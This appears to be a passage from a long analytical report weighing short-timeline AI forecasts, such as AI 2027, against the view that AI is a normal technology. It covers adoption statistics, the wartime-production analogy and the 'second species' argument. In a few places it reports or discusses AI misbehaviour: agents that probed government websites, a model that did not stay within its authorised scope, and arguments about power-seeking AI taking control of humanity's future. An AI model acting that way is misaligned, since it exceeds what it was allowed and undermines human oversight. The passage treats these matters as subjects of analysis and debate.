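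This counts against Narayanan's claim on the podcast Hard Fork in 2025, which *AI normal technology* (2025) quotes, that "it actually doesn't seem like technology adoption is getting faster." So does Comin and Mestieri's finding that newer technologies reach most countries sooner. His argument is much stronger if "adoption" means intensity of use.

### From users to hours

Narayanan and Kapoor respond to such user counts mainly by pointing to the low share of work hours in which people use AI. Their figure for August 2024 is a wide range, 0.5–3.5%, because survey respondents reported their time in brackets. For example, someone who used AI for 15 minutes to an hour on each day of a five-day, 40-hour week used it for 1.25 to 5 hours, or 3% to 12.5% of the week. Adding up the low and high ends across all workers, and counting non-users as zero, gives the lower and upper bounds. Bick and colleagues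 report the midpoint in the quarterly series, according to their notes to *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted*.

The estimate soon rose to a range of 1.3–5.4% for November 2024, according to the St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity*. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that the midpoint has since risen from 4.1% to 6.3% by the second quarter of 2026. Over roughly the same period, the share of employees who had used AI for work in the past week grew from 28.2% to 39.2%.

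Dividing hours by weekly users gives a rough measure of how heavily each person uses AI. This rose from about 14.5% of working time to 16%, or from 5.8 to 6.4 hours in a 40-hour week. Most of the growth in hours therefore came from new users rather than heavier use. AI agents became much more capable during this period, so the small increase supports Narayanan's view that habits change more slowly than the technology.

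If the share of work hours keeps rising by about 1.3 percentage points a year, it will reach a quarter around 2040. If it instead keeps growing by the same percentage each year, it will reach a quarter in 2031 or 2032. Both projections match today's figures, and less than two years of data is too little to show which is right.

AI has spread to many kinds of jobs without becoming routine in most of them. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) asked workers which of their tasks they used it for. In more than 80% of occupations and for more than 40% of tasks, at least a fifth of workers used it. The share reached half in only 40% of occupations and for fewer than 3% of tasks, according to the St. Louis Fed's summary of the study.

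### How the ranking changes

AI can rank first or second depending on the measure. The table compares AI with the closest earlier technology for which a figure exists. The first two rows cover only ChatGPT, and the others cover AI more broadly.

| Measure | AI | Earlier technology | Faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to 100 million users | About 2 months | Pokémon Go (2016): at least as fast | Pokémon Go, or a tie |
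| Share of world population | 14% after nearly 4 years | Internet: about 5% after 4 years | AI |
| Share of US firms | 22% after less than 4 years | No matching figure for the PC | Unknown |
| Share of US work hours | 6.3% after 3.5 years | PC: 25% of workers after 3 years, hours unknown | Depends on hours per user |

ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users equal about 14% of the world's roughly 8.3 billion people. Share of world population is a fairer measure for old technologies than number of users, because 100 million people were 4% of humanity in 1950 and little more than 1% in 2023. By this measure, AI has still spread much faster than the internet did, although it could do so only because billions of people were already online.

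The last row has no winner because the 1984 survey did not ask how long people used their computers. If a quarter of workers used computers, they would have had to spend a quarter of their time on them, or two hours of an eight-hour day, to match AI's 6.3% of all working hours. Many early users were secretaries and clerks, who could easily have spent more than two hours a day on them. PCs may therefore have taken up a larger share of working hours in 1984 than AI does now, despite having fewer users.

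The evidence can support the claim that generative AI has reached a larger share of American adults than the PC or the internet had at the same age. No row in the table supports "fastest-spreading technology ever" without qualification. More than half of the world's population had received a COVID-19 vaccine by the end of 2021, about a year after the first campaigns began. The vaccines are a poor precedent for a chatbot because governments bought and distributed them, but a claim about every technology has to include them.

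### Access and diffusion

In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor summarise their objection as "deployment is not diffusion". One has to know how many people actually use a new capability, for how long and for what, as well as how many could use it. Their main example is the slow uptake of ChatGPT's reasoning models.

Narayanan and Kapoor think that instant access to new AI capabilities has made diffusion only slightly faster, while making it feel dramatically faster. People who got the internet at home in the 1990s had usually waited for PCs to become cheaper, and had practised at work or at a friend's house in the meantime. The connection was slow and there were few websites, so their use grew along with what was available. By contrast, new AI capabilities reach everybody at once, and people constantly have to decide whether to use them.

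Bick and colleagues' study of job tasks supports the distinction between access and use. They found that some people consistently use AI for more tasks than others who do similar work. Estimates of which jobs AI could help with explain only about half of the variation between workers. Anyone in the survey could have opened a free chatbot, so much of the remaining variation probably comes from habit, skill, trust or an employer's rules.

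The word "slightly" is harder to defend. Removing the cost of access is a plausible reason why AI reached 60% of adults in half the time the internet took. Narayanan and Kapoor say the slow part is what users and organisations do afterwards, and an early user count is little evidence about that either way.

### Hours, importance and revenue

Alexander answers that time spent using a technology is a poor measure of how transformative it is. He writes that the average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon, yet Amazon is clearly important. An official could have obtained a tariff policy from a chatbot in a single session, and Alexander's point holds whether or not one did. A doctor who spends two minutes asking about a drug interaction may prevent a death, while another user may spend all afternoon generating pictures for fun.

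His point has become stronger as people have begun to use agents, because hours of use are a worse measure of agents in 2026 than they were of chatbots in 2024. The survey asks how long workers use AI, but a programmer may spend ten minutes giving an agent instructions and then leave it to work for hours. If people delegate more, AI could do a growing share of the work while the hours they report stay flat or fall.

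But the Amazon comparison also supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. A few minutes of shopping matter because of the warehouses, lorries and suppliers behind the website, which Amazon spent many years building. Brief use can have large effects when the rest of a system has already adapted to the technology, and they expect that adaptation to be slow for AI.

The forecasters suggest another measure, how much people are willing to pay. According to Epoch AI, the annualised revenues of the major AI companies grew more than tenfold in the two years after ChatGPT's release. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to over $20 billion in 2025, Sherwood News (2026) reported in *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says*. By September 2026 it was nearly $70 billion, according to *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Axios, 2026), but this figure is less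 certain because it comes from unnamed sources.

One advantage of revenue as a measure is that people seldom keep paying for something they never use. It includes payment for work that agents do without human supervision, and it gives more weight to a firm that depends on AI than to someone who tried a chatbot once. But revenue measures what customers pay, which can differ greatly from the value they receive. Most of ChatGPT's users pay nothing, so revenue leaves out whatever they gain. Firms may also be paying for trials that they will later abandon. Adding up the revenues of several companies counts some money twice, because a firm that sells a coding tool pays part of its income to the developer of the model the tool uses.

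Even the uncertain $70 billion equals only roughly 0.2% of US output, although OpenAI earns part of it abroad. It comes to about $58 per year for each of the 1.2 billion weekly users. The remarkable growth rate supports the forecasters, but the level is closer to what one would expect at this stage under the normal technology view.

### Which measure fits which forecast

User counts are useful for forecasting AI's direct influence on people, such as how many will ask it for medical advice or become attached to a chatbot companion. For these effects, 1.2 billion weekly users is already a large number, and use outside work matters as much as use at work.

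Forecasting economic growth from AI requires estimates of the share of work AI does and the productivity gain on that work. Hours of AI use are a reasonable proxy for now, if someone also tracks what agents do unattended. Firm surveys are more useful for judging whether organisations have changed, especially if they weight firms by employment and ask how each firm uses AI. Without that detail, the 22% of firms that answered yes could have redesigned their business or just bought one subscription.

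The scenario in *AI 2027* depends on adoption by AI companies, the government and the military, so national averages can neither confirm nor refute it. AI could take over research inside a few companies while Americans still used it for less than 10% of their work hours. ChatGPT could also gain another billion users without speeding up AI research. The surveys of programmers are more relevant because writing code is part of that research, though most programmers do not work at AI companies. The AI Futures Project also cites a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI "daily or several times a week". This is more relevant to the scenario than any count of ChatGPT users, but it does not show whether the employees used AI to draft emails or to make policy.

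Revenue matters to *AI 2027* because developers need money for the computing power that the scenario requires. Rapid growth makes it easier for them to finance new data centres, however customers use the product. Hours of AI use and output are a better test of the normal technology view than spending. If AI assisted a quarter of all work by 2031, and output rose with it, that view's estimate of "decades" would look too slow even without an intelligence explosion.

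## Wartime production

*AI 2027* describes a scenario in which AI transforms the physical economy, which surveys of ChatGPT users cannot test. In 2028, the United States and China create special economic zones, waive regulations there and let superintelligent AI direct the construction of factories. By the end of the year, the factories are producing a million robots a month. *AI 2027* cites the Second World War as its precedent for this speed, when American industry switched from making cars to making aircraft, tanks and ships.

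Critics of the view that AI is a normal technology use the Second World War as their most direct answer to the argument that AI will spread slowly, as electrification did. American manufacturers took decades to redesign their factories around electric motors, but under a wartime government they reorganised much of the country's industry in about three years.

### The estimate of one year

Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* separates the bottlenecks that could delay superintelligence from those that could delay automation afterwards, such as the time it takes to build a factory. The wartime comparison concerns only the later delays, so someone could accept it and still doubt that superintelligence will arrive soon.

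Kokotajlo set out the argument in his June 2025 Bankless debate with Narayanan. He starts from the time American industry took to convert during the war and asks how much faster superintelligent managers would be. In many fields the best people work several times faster than ordinary professionals, and SpaceX seems to him to progress about five times as fast as Boeing. He argues that when performance varies this much, it would be a strange coincidence if the best performer so far were already close to the limit. Superintelligent managers should therefore be faster than the best humans by a similar factor, and the conversion might take a third or a fifth as long as it did in the war.

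Alexander gave a starting figure of about three years in *2027 Intelligence Explosion*, an interview he and Kokotajlo did with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. This was the fastest conversion the group could find, measured from the decision to make bombers to the point where factories were producing one an hour. Alexander called the process a "comedy of errors" and thought superintelligence could do it three times faster, in about one year.

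A footnote in *AI 2027* instead gives a "very uncertain" estimate of about five for the speedup. That would shorten a three-year conversion to about seven months, and would give one year only if the wartime conversion took five years. Kokotajlo reached a similar factor by different reasoning when he spoke to 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. If Musk is twice as fast as other leading industrialists, and superintelligence is at least twice as fast as Musk, the combined speedup is at least four. But if the wartime managers were already as good as Musk, only the second doubling applies, and three years becomes eighteen months.

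The table gives the length of the conversion in months under different assumptions.

| Wartime period | 2 times faster | 3 times faster | 5 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years: one bomber factory, from decision to full output | 18 | 12 | 7 |
| 4 years: a new bomber, from prototype order to mass production | 24 | 16 | 10 |
| 5 years: the whole aircraft industry, 1939 to 1944 | 30 | 20 | 12 |

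All the answers fall between seven months and two and a half years. Changing the precedent makes a bigger difference. American factories waited fifteen to forty years, depending on the starting date, for the main gains from electricity. Dividing that by five gives three to eight years.

Kokotajlo thinks the calculation already allows for bottlenecks. Regulations and shortages also slowed the wartime conversion, so the three years include those delays. He says a critic would have to name a specific bottleneck whose delay superintelligence could not shorten, and that the minerals people have suggested to him are not nearly scarce enough.

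The starting figure of three years is right, but dividing all of it by five assumes that every delay shrinks fivefold. Suppose one of those years went to delays that better management could not shorten, such as waiting for machine tools that other factories also needed. The other two years would shrink to about five months, for a total of about seventeen months, and no improvement in management could bring the total below a year.

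Patel was more sceptical. He pointed out that bombers were much simpler than humanoid robots, and Alexander replied that 1940s factories were also much simpler than today's. Kokotajlo asked how long a robot economy would take to become self-sufficient if superintelligence arrived in early 2028 and the US president was eager to deploy it. Patel tentatively said it would take until about 2040. Kokotajlo summarised the disagreement as being between ten years and one year.

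*The AI industrial explosion part 2*, a model of an economy after full automation, gives an answer between the two. It uses energy production as a proxy for the size of the economy and finds that energy production could double within roughly four years, but not within the first two, because the industries that make machines and other capital goods are a small part of the US economy and have to expand first. The model holds consumption fixed, whereas wartime governments rationed it, so a government willing to lower living standards might grow the economy faster.

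A million robots a month is still an ambitious target. Alexander compared it with Tesla, which he thought made about a quarter as many cars. Tesla made about 1.8 million cars in 2024, or 150,000 a month, so the target is closer to seven times its output. But a humanoid robot weighs far less than a car. A million robots of 70 kilograms each would weigh about as much as 35,000 two-tonne cars, although the scenario also requires heavier machines for mining and construction.

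### SpaceX and Boeing

The factor of five is the least well-supported number in the argument, because Kokotajlo did not say what he was measuring. SpaceX and Boeing did once start the same job at the same time, when NASA hired both in September 2014 to carry astronauts to the International Space Station. SpaceX first flew a crew in May 2020 and Boeing in June 2024, so Boeing took about 1.7 times as long. Boeing also had the larger contract, and its capsule came back without its crew after technical problems.

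The gap is much larger when measured by launches. SpaceX's Falcon rockets flew more than 130 times in 2024, while United Launch Alliance, which Boeing and Lockheed Martin own, launched five rockets. But most of the SpaceX flights carried its own Starlink satellites, so the gap partly reflects how much each company had to launch. SpaceX is less than twice as fast or more than twenty times as fast, depending on the measure, and neither measure concerns converting factories.

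Alexander has a plausible explanation of how superintelligence could widen the gap. He attributes SpaceX's speed partly to Musk pressing individual workers to finish each part sooner, which Musk has limited time to do. If a rocket has 10,000 parts in its supply chain, a separate copy of an AI could supervise each one full-time. This would help wherever managers' attention is scarce, but less where engineers have to build something, test it and wait for it to fail. Patel noted that SpaceX had needed two decades of such experiments.

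Narayanan replied with the bottleneck argument he also applies to the internet. A surgeon who operates twice as quickly does not double the number of patients a hospital can treat. Kokotajlo answered that his comparison is between whole companies. SpaceX also has to design, test, buy equipment and fix its assembly lines, he said, and it still outperforms the companies he compared it with.

That answers the example of the surgeon, but a company is still much smaller than an economy. SpaceX could recruit unusually good engineers and buy from suppliers with spare capacity. If thousands of factories converted at once, they would compete for the same machine tools and skilled workers, as American factories did during the war.

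### What American industry achieved

*Aircraft and Equipment*, a set of wartime statistics, records how many military aircraft the factories delivered each year. The totals include some aircraft built in Canada with American money. "Very heavy" bombers were mostly B-29s, a new design, while heavy bombers were mainly B-17s and B-24s, which first flew before the United States entered the war.

| Year | All military aircraft | Heavy bombers | Very heavy bombers |
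|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 6,028 | 61 | 0 |
| 1941 | 19,445 | 318 | 1 |
| 1942 | 47,675 | 2,615 | 3 |
| 1943 | 85,433 | 9,524 | 92 |
| 1944 | 95,272 | 15,173 | 1,161 |

Total aircraft output rose nearly sixteenfold between 1940 and 1944. Output of aircraft other than trainers grew even faster, because trainers made up almost half of the total in 1940 but only 8% in 1944. Smithsonian magazine's *300,000 Airplanes* puts 1939 output at only 921 warplanes, which makes the increase over five years about a hundredfold. Output levelled off in 1944, partly because factories were by then building more aircraft than the forces could use, according to *World War II*, a history of the industry.

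U.S. aircraft production fell well short of the government's targets. After the attack on Pearl Harbor, President Roosevelt called for 60,000 aircraft in 1942 and 125,000 in 1943. Industry delivered about four fifths of the first target and two thirds of the second.

Alexander's three-year figure matches the history of Willow Run, Ford's bomber plant near Ypsilanti, Michigan. In January 1941 Ford's head of production, Charles Sorensen, visited the San Diego factory that made the B-24 and sketched a plan for building one bomber an hour. Construction started that spring. By the end of 1942 the plant had finished only 56 bombers, and people were calling it "Will It Run". Ford had made expensive steel dies to stamp out thousands of identical parts, but the Army kept changing the design. The plant was also far from Detroit and short of workers. Its best month was August 1944, when it produced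 428 bombers. That is one every 1.7 hours around the clock, so the plant made a bomber an hour only if we count just the hours it was working.

Willow Run is an odd precedent for converting car factories, because Ford built it on farmland. Car companies did convert existing plants to make engines, tanks and trucks, but aircraft companies assembled most of the planes. Alexander also told Patel that the government built workers' housing alongside the giant new factories and "then everything went very quickly", but at Willow Run a housing shortage contributed to the delay.

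The shipyards improved faster, cutting the time to build a Liberty ship, a simple cargo vessel, from 244 days for the first one in 1941 to an average of about 42 days by 1943. One yard launched a ship less than five days after laying its keel, but that was a publicity stunt with parts prepared in advance. American yards built about 2,700 Liberty ships in all.

Penicillin is a closer comparison for a technology that still needs research. In mid-1942 the United States had enough to treat about ten patients. According to the American Chemical Society's history of the drug, production rose from 21 billion units in 1943 to 1,663 billion in 1944 and more than 6,800 billion in 1945. Researchers in Peoria, Illinois, had found a better nutrient for the mould and a more productive strain, and companies learned to grow the mould in deep tanks. Pfizer converted a disused ice factory in Brooklyn into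 a penicillin plant in about six months.

At the same time, hundreds of American and British chemists were trying to make penicillin without the mould. They had generous funding and the same wartime urgency, but nobody managed a practical synthesis until 1957. Urgency made it possible to scale up fermentation, which already worked on a small scale, but did not produce the discovery that synthesis required. How well this precedent fits the robot economy depends largely on whether the necessary robots already work on a small scale, as fermentation did in 1942, or still require a discovery, as synthesis did. Kokotajlo thinks that prototypes such as Tesla's Optimus mainly need better control, and that superintelligence could provide it.

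### Why it was possible

Manufacturers took little financial risk. The government promised to buy what they made, and the Defense Plant Corporation, a federal agency, paid for factories and leased them to companies, as Smithsonian magazine describes. Companies therefore did not risk owning useless bomber plants after the war. The government could afford this because defence spending rose from under 2% of national output in 1940 to about 37% at its peak, according to federal budget records.

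The country also had spare workers and machines. About one worker in seven was still unemployed in 1940, if people on government relief projects are counted as unemployed. In *AI 2027*, the spare workers are people whom AI has displaced. They move to the special economic zones for high salaries, and AI guides them through each task by phone. This part of the scenario is coherent, but it requires AI to put millions of people out of work first.

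Most of the early gains came from established designs. The Liberty ship was a modified British freighter with an old-fashioned steam engine. The B-29 was a new design with a pressurised cabin and new engines. The Army ordered prototypes in 1940. The programme had the highest priority, and four years later factories delivered about 1,200 of the bombers. If superintelligence has to design new robots as well as produce them, the B-29's four years are a better starting estimate than Willow Run's three.

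Preparation had begun before the United States entered the war. Britain and France were ordering American aircraft by 1939, and Roosevelt called for 50,000 planes a year in May 1940. The United States had entered the First World War without such preparation. In 1917 Congress voted $640 million for aircraft, and officials planned to build more than 20,000 within about a year. When the war ended in November 1918, American pilots at the front were still flying mostly French and British planes. The government had money, political will and the help of car companies, but the aircraft industry was tiny and had no modern combat design of its own.

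*AI 2027* notes that many other countries also converted to war economies in the 1940s, but the forecasters take their three-year figure from the American bomber programme alone. Alexander said they had looked for the fastest conversion in history, which means they chose the case for its outcome. According to figures in the historian Richard Overy's *The Air War* (1980), aircraft production between 1940 and 1944 rose about sixfold in Japan, fourfold in Germany and the Soviet Union, and less than twofold in Britain. Several of these countries had rearmed earlier, so they had less room to grow, and enemy action disrupted their factories. The United States was safe from bombing and rich in oil and steel. Its conversion is a good guide to what a country can do under excellent conditions, which is how Kokotajlo uses it, but not to what usually happens.

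Kokotajlo's other example is Ukraine, which makes several million drones a year. He guesses that it made a few hundred at the start of the war with Russia. Ukraine, too, was scaling up something that already existed, since small drones use many parts from the consumer electronics industry.

### How much came from learning

Economists have often used Liberty ships to illustrate learning by doing, the improvement that comes from repeating a task. The forecasters apply the same idea to superintelligence, which they expect to learn more from each attempt than people do. Alexander cites Wright's law, under which efficiency improves by a steady percentage each time cumulative production doubles.

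In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (2001), the economist Peter Thompson found from shipyard records that earlier studies had overlooked investment. The yards were adding cranes, welding equipment and space for assembling large sections while their workers gained experience. A study that compares only hours of work with the number of ships already built attributes the whole improvement to experience. When Thompson allowed for the new equipment, the estimated effect of learning fell by roughly half. A small part of the apparent gain also came from lower quality, since some of the hastily welded hulls cracked.

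This affects the multiplier because a fast learner could speed up only the half that came from experience. The other half depended on equipment that someone had to make and deliver. In the scenario, robots would eventually make the equipment too, but the first factories would have to get theirs from the existing economy.

In *The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization for the Second World War* (2022), the economic historian Alexander Field finds that total factor productivity in manufacturing, meaning output relative to the labour and capital used, fell between 1941 and 1945. The large increase in US output came mainly from using far more workers, machines and hours. Field blames the fall in productivity on the sudden switch to unfamiliar products, shortages of materials, and firms that hoarded supplies. He attributes the country's productive capacity largely to progress during the 1930s.

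The one-year estimate concerns how fast output can change, not how efficiently, so Field's finding does not refute it. In one respect the finding helps the forecasters, because hoarding and badly timed deliveries are failures of coordination, and a better planner could have avoided many of them. The rubber shortage, by contrast, arose because Japan had captured the plantations that supplied most of the world's rubber. The United States got around it by raising its output of synthetic rubber from about 8,000 tons in 1941 to more than 700,000 in 1944. The switch to synthetic rubber is a good example of Kokotajlo's argument that a capable planner can often find a way around a bottleneck, but it took more than two years.

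### Mobilisation as a political choice

In the debate, Narayanan allowed that a country on a war footing could move much faster. If the United States suspended civil liberties and reoriented its whole economy, he said, things could go "qualitatively very differently". But he objected that nobody has to do this. He argued that each side would mobilise only because it assumed the other was about to, and he worried that a forecast like *AI 2027* encourages that assumption. He advised against approaching AI as if in wartime.

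He would also count such a mobilisation as a failure even if no catastrophe followed. If a government put AI in charge of factories and gave it legal authority, he said, "we've already lost". He wants ordinary institutions such as banks, schools and hospitals to refuse to give AI that kind of power. He expects public distrust of AI to produce a backlash if companies seek an authoritarian partnership with the government.

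Kokotajlo took the charge of a self-fulfilling prophecy seriously, calling it his main worry about *AI 2027* and probably the reason if he came to regret the scenario on his deathbed. But he believes that AI companies are already aiming for roughly what it depicts. He also thinks that if he did not raise the subject of China, the companies would a year later, when they wanted the government to cut regulations. He is therefore gambling that the scenario does more to alert people than to hasten a race. In *SE Gyges' response to AI 2027*, a commenter quotes a footnote disclaiming any wish for a self-fulfilling effect and adding that "we hope that what we depict does not come to pass".

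A forecast can have effects that the forecaster did not intend. Narayanan's objection concerns what forecasters should publish, and it is not evidence that the forecast is false, since a prediction of a race would be more accurate if it helped to cause one. Neither Narayanan nor Kokotajlo, who replied to him, offered evidence of how the scenario had influenced governments, which leaves a gap in both arguments.

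Kokotajlo and Alexander are closer to Narayanan on substance than they first seem. Kokotajlo agreed that a civilisation which has to rely on its superintelligent AI having the right values has already made a mistake, and he told 80,000 Hours that he hopes governments will coordinate instead of racing. Alexander conceded to Patel that without an arms race, superintelligent AI would probably stay in its data centre until someone gave it permission to do more. The one-year estimate therefore assumes an arms race, and Narayanan mainly disputes that assumption.

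The forecasters have two reasons to expect the condition to hold. The first is rivalry between countries. Lifland repeated on AXRP in August 2026 that if one country does not put AI in charge of an industrial build-up, another will, and will then overpower it. Kokotajlo adds that a superintelligent AI would recognise this danger and explain it to any leader who had not. The second reason is profit. Kokotajlo expects investors made rich by superintelligence to pay for robot factories even without a threat from China. But the profit motive did not make owners redesign their factories quickly for electricity, and only rivalry resembles the cause of the wartime speed.

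### Investment and rivalry in 2026

Spending on AI is very large for peacetime. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned about $725 billion of capital investment for 2026, up 77% in a year (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). That is a little over 2% of US output, though not all of it is for AI or in the United States. Matching the wartime peak of 37% of output would take nearly $12 trillion a year.

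In 1940, defence took an even smaller share of output than AI investment does now, and that share grew about twentyfold within three years. Low spending today therefore cannot rule out mobilisation later, particularly as Kokotajlo expects governments to mobilise only once superintelligence exists. But the growth after 1940 came from a government that could tax, borrow and ration, while the investment of 2026 comes mostly from private companies, which can cut it if customers or lenders lose interest. Today's investment also pays for data centres rather than the conversion of car factories.

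The political signs are mixed. President Trump said in September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue*. Days earlier, the two governments had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, according to *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026). The dialogue gives each country a way to check the assumption Narayanan fears, that the other is about to race. But it does not limit what either country builds, and rivals have often talked while arming.

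The laboratories have also slowed down at times. In September, OpenAI paused training of its latest models after its agents probed government websites, and said it would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards, according to *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (Associated Press, 2026). The company also decided not to release a newer model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026). In *AI 2027*, by contrast, the leading company continues after similar warnings because China is close behind.

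These pauses may be short, and a company can pause more easily while it believes it is ahead. Still, they were a company's own decisions, in a year when no government had taken control of production, guaranteed to buy the output or restricted civilian industry to make room for AI. Rivalry with China is the only wartime condition clearly present in 2026, and so far it has led to heavy private investment without a war economy.

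## The arrival of a more capable species

The wartime comparison treats superintelligent AI as an unusually fast manager working for a government. Short-timeline forecasters also make a bolder comparison, likening AI to a second intelligent species that competes with humanity. If they are right, the spread of electric motors and computers is a poor guide to AI's effects, because motors don't pursue goals. Narayanan and Kapoor open their essay by rejecting visions of the future, both hopeful and fearful, that treat AI as "akin to a separate species".

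### The argument

Kokotajlo defended the comparison in his debate with Narayanan on Bankless. His argument has three premises:

1. AI will act as an agent, meaning that it will pursue goals by itself and learn as it goes.
2. It will match or exceed the best humans at every important cognitive task.
3. It will multiply much faster than people can.

He concludes that such AI would compete with humanity economically, if not militarily, as a new species would.

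He partly builds the premise about agency into his definition of superintelligence, which includes "operating autonomously as an agent in the world" among the tasks at which a superintelligent system beats the best humans. But an AI system could be excellent at science or strategy without anyone letting it act on its own. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021) asks separately whether a system has advanced capabilities, whether it makes and carries out plans, and whether it understands what it would gain by having power over people. He expects strong incentives to build systems with all three, but someone could reject that claim and still accept that AI will become very capable.

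Narayanan disputes the premise about capability, arguing that most tasks are more like writing than chess. Faster calculation would help writers little, because they are limited by their knowledge of the world, disagreement over what good writing is, and how persuasive any text can be. Kokotajlo replied that AI only has to be slightly better than the best humans at each task to meet his definition. Narayanan then asked why a slight advantage would transform the economy, since nobody would expect that if people became slightly better at something.

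Kokotajlo's answer relies on speed and numbers. He imagines a million copies thinking 50 times as fast as a person, though he does not simply multiply the two figures. His group estimated that AI systems slightly better than the best human researchers would make AI research about 25 times as fast. AI systems that think 30 times as fast as people but run experiments on the same computers have only a thirtieth as much computing power for each day's worth of thinking. To estimate how much of the advantage this would cancel, one of the group's methods used a poll of researchers at AI companies about how much slower their work would go with less computing power.

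The best-supported premise is that AI systems can be copied. Carlsmith notes that people can duplicate and edit artificial systems much more easily than brains. But each running copy needs chips and electricity, so the number of AI workers can grow only as fast as companies build data centres or reduce the computing power each copy uses. In Kokotajlo's account, the AI systems eventually help build the chip factories.

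### A million aliens

To show why a slight advantage would be enough, Kokotajlo asked the Bankless audience to imagine a million aliens landing on Earth, each a little better than the best human at everything. Their number doubles every six months.

The population would reach 4 million after one year, 16 million after two and about 1 billion after five. After 13 doublings, or six and a half years, it would be 8.2 billion, about the number of people alive today. The aliens would matter long before that, because within two years they would outnumber the world's full-time researchers, of whom UNESCO counted just under nine million in 2018. This fits Kokotajlo's remark that the aliens would be "a competitive species" in a couple of years.

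The result depends heavily on the doubling time. If the population doubled every two years, it would take 26 years to reach 8 billion, which is closer to the "decades" of the normal technology view than to the forecasters' dates. The initial population matters much less. Starting with 100,000 aliens instead of a million would add only about 20 months to the original six and a half years.

The thought experiment shows that small individual advantages can add up to a large collective one, but not that AI will be in the aliens' position. The aliens arrive with their own aims and no owner, whereas AI systems start out on a company's computers, using electricity the company pays for.

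Kokotajlo thinks one difference between AI and aliens makes AI more dangerous. People would probably unite against aliens and hesitate to let them run the army, he said, but AI companies will assure everyone that their systems are under control. He then partly took back the point about aliens, because people had often put powerful newcomers in charge during the history of colonialism.

### The second species argument

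The same comparison appears in an older argument about whether humans could lose control of AI. In *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020), the AI researcher Richard Ngo called it the "second species argument". He reasoned that people will build AI much more intelligent than themselves, that it will pursue large-scale goals of its own, that those goals will conflict with human ones, and that it will therefore gain control of humanity's future. The argument includes no date for this.

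Carlsmith describes a version of the argument that uses chimpanzees. Their fate depends on humans, supposedly because humans are more intelligent rather than stronger. If chimpanzees had had a say in whether to create humans, they should have been careful, and by the same reasoning humans should be careful about creating something more intelligent than themselves.

Carlsmith finds this "suggestive, but far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice, so an advantage in intelligence does not always bring control. A lone human without education or tools might do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments, which suggests that human power comes largely from groups and accumulated culture. His most important objection is that chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, while people will control much of the process that produces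 AI, though perhaps not well enough. He still thinks the comparison justifies caution, because intelligent agents have changed the planet so much.

Kokotajlo made a related point on Undark. Humans have driven many species to extinction, he said, almost always as a side effect of pursuing something else. A powerful AI system that did not care whether people lived would therefore endanger them, even if it did not hate them. The history of extinctions supports this argument only if AI systems end up with goals that disregard people.

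### Modern humans and Neanderthals

The closest evolutionary precedent is the spread of modern humans into Europe, where Neanderthals had lived for hundreds of thousands of years. Tom Higham and colleagues (2014) dated remains from 40 sites and concluded that Neanderthals had disappeared from Europe by about 40,000 years ago. They estimated that the two groups overlapped there for 2,600 to 5,400 years.

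Modern humans did not always prevail when they moved into new regions. Some lived in what is now Israel roughly 100,000 years ago, but Neanderthals occupied the region later. At the Mandrin cave in southern France, Ludovic Slimak and colleagues (2022) found signs that modern humans arrived about 54,000 years ago and that Neanderthals later returned. Some of the early modern humans in Europe left no detectable descendants among later Europeans.

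Genetic evidence also complicates the idea of one species replacing another. Neanderthals disappeared as a separate population, but people whose ancestors lived outside Africa inherit roughly 2% of their DNA from them. Leonardo Iasi and colleagues (2024) used ancient and modern genomes to estimate that most of the interbreeding between Neanderthals and modern humans took place over about 7,000 years, beginning around 50,000 years ago.

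It is unclear whether greater intelligence caused the Neanderthals' extinction. Paola Villa and Wil Roebroeks (2014) reviewed claims that Neanderthals had worse weapons, narrower diets or less capacity for symbols, and found that the archaeological record did not support them. Neanderthals also lived in small, scattered groups. In simulations by Krist Vaesen and colleagues (2019), inbreeding, difficulty in finding mates and random fluctuations in births and deaths could have been enough to wipe out such populations, even without competition from modern humans. Other researchers still think that larger social networks or better technology gave modern humans an advantage. The precedent is awkward for the forecasters because greater intelligence, which is supposed to produce the outcome, may not have been decisive.

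Modern humans replaced Neanderthals slowly partly because humans reproduce slowly, which weakens the slow pace as an objection to the comparison. Suppose modern humans began as 1% of a region's population, and the ratio of modern humans to Neanderthals rose by 5% in each generation of 25 years. They would make up 99% after about 190 generations, or 4,700 years, which is within Higham's range. If AI systems doubled every six months while the human population stayed the same, they would go from 1% to 99% of the combined population in less than seven years. The 5% figure is invented, but the example shows why the Neanderthals' timetable is a poor guide to the spread of AI systems, which companies can copy.

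In a second case, extinction followed the arrival of humans much faster. Polynesians settled New Zealand around the thirteenth century, and the moa, a group of large flightless birds, were extinct within about 150 years, while the settlers were still very few, according to Richard Holdaway and colleagues (2014). The moa were prey rather than rivals, so this case is more relevant to Kokotajlo's point about side effects than to competition between two intelligent species.

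### Hanson's growth modes

Robin Hanson's 2008 forecast for AI built on his earlier work in economic history, which offers a different kind of precedent. In Hanson (2000), *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, he fitted curves to estimates of world output over two million years. He found that history could be divided into three "growth modes", which he called hunting, farming and industry. Within each mode the economy doubled at a roughly steady rate, and each new mode was far faster than the last. In round numbers, his doubling times are:

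| Growth mode | Time for the economy to double | Speed compared with the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 225,000 years | |
| Farming | 900 years | 250 times as fast |
| Industry | 15 years | 60 times as fast |

If another growth mode followed and were 60 times as fast as industry, the economy would double every three months. At 250 times as fast, it would double about every three weeks.

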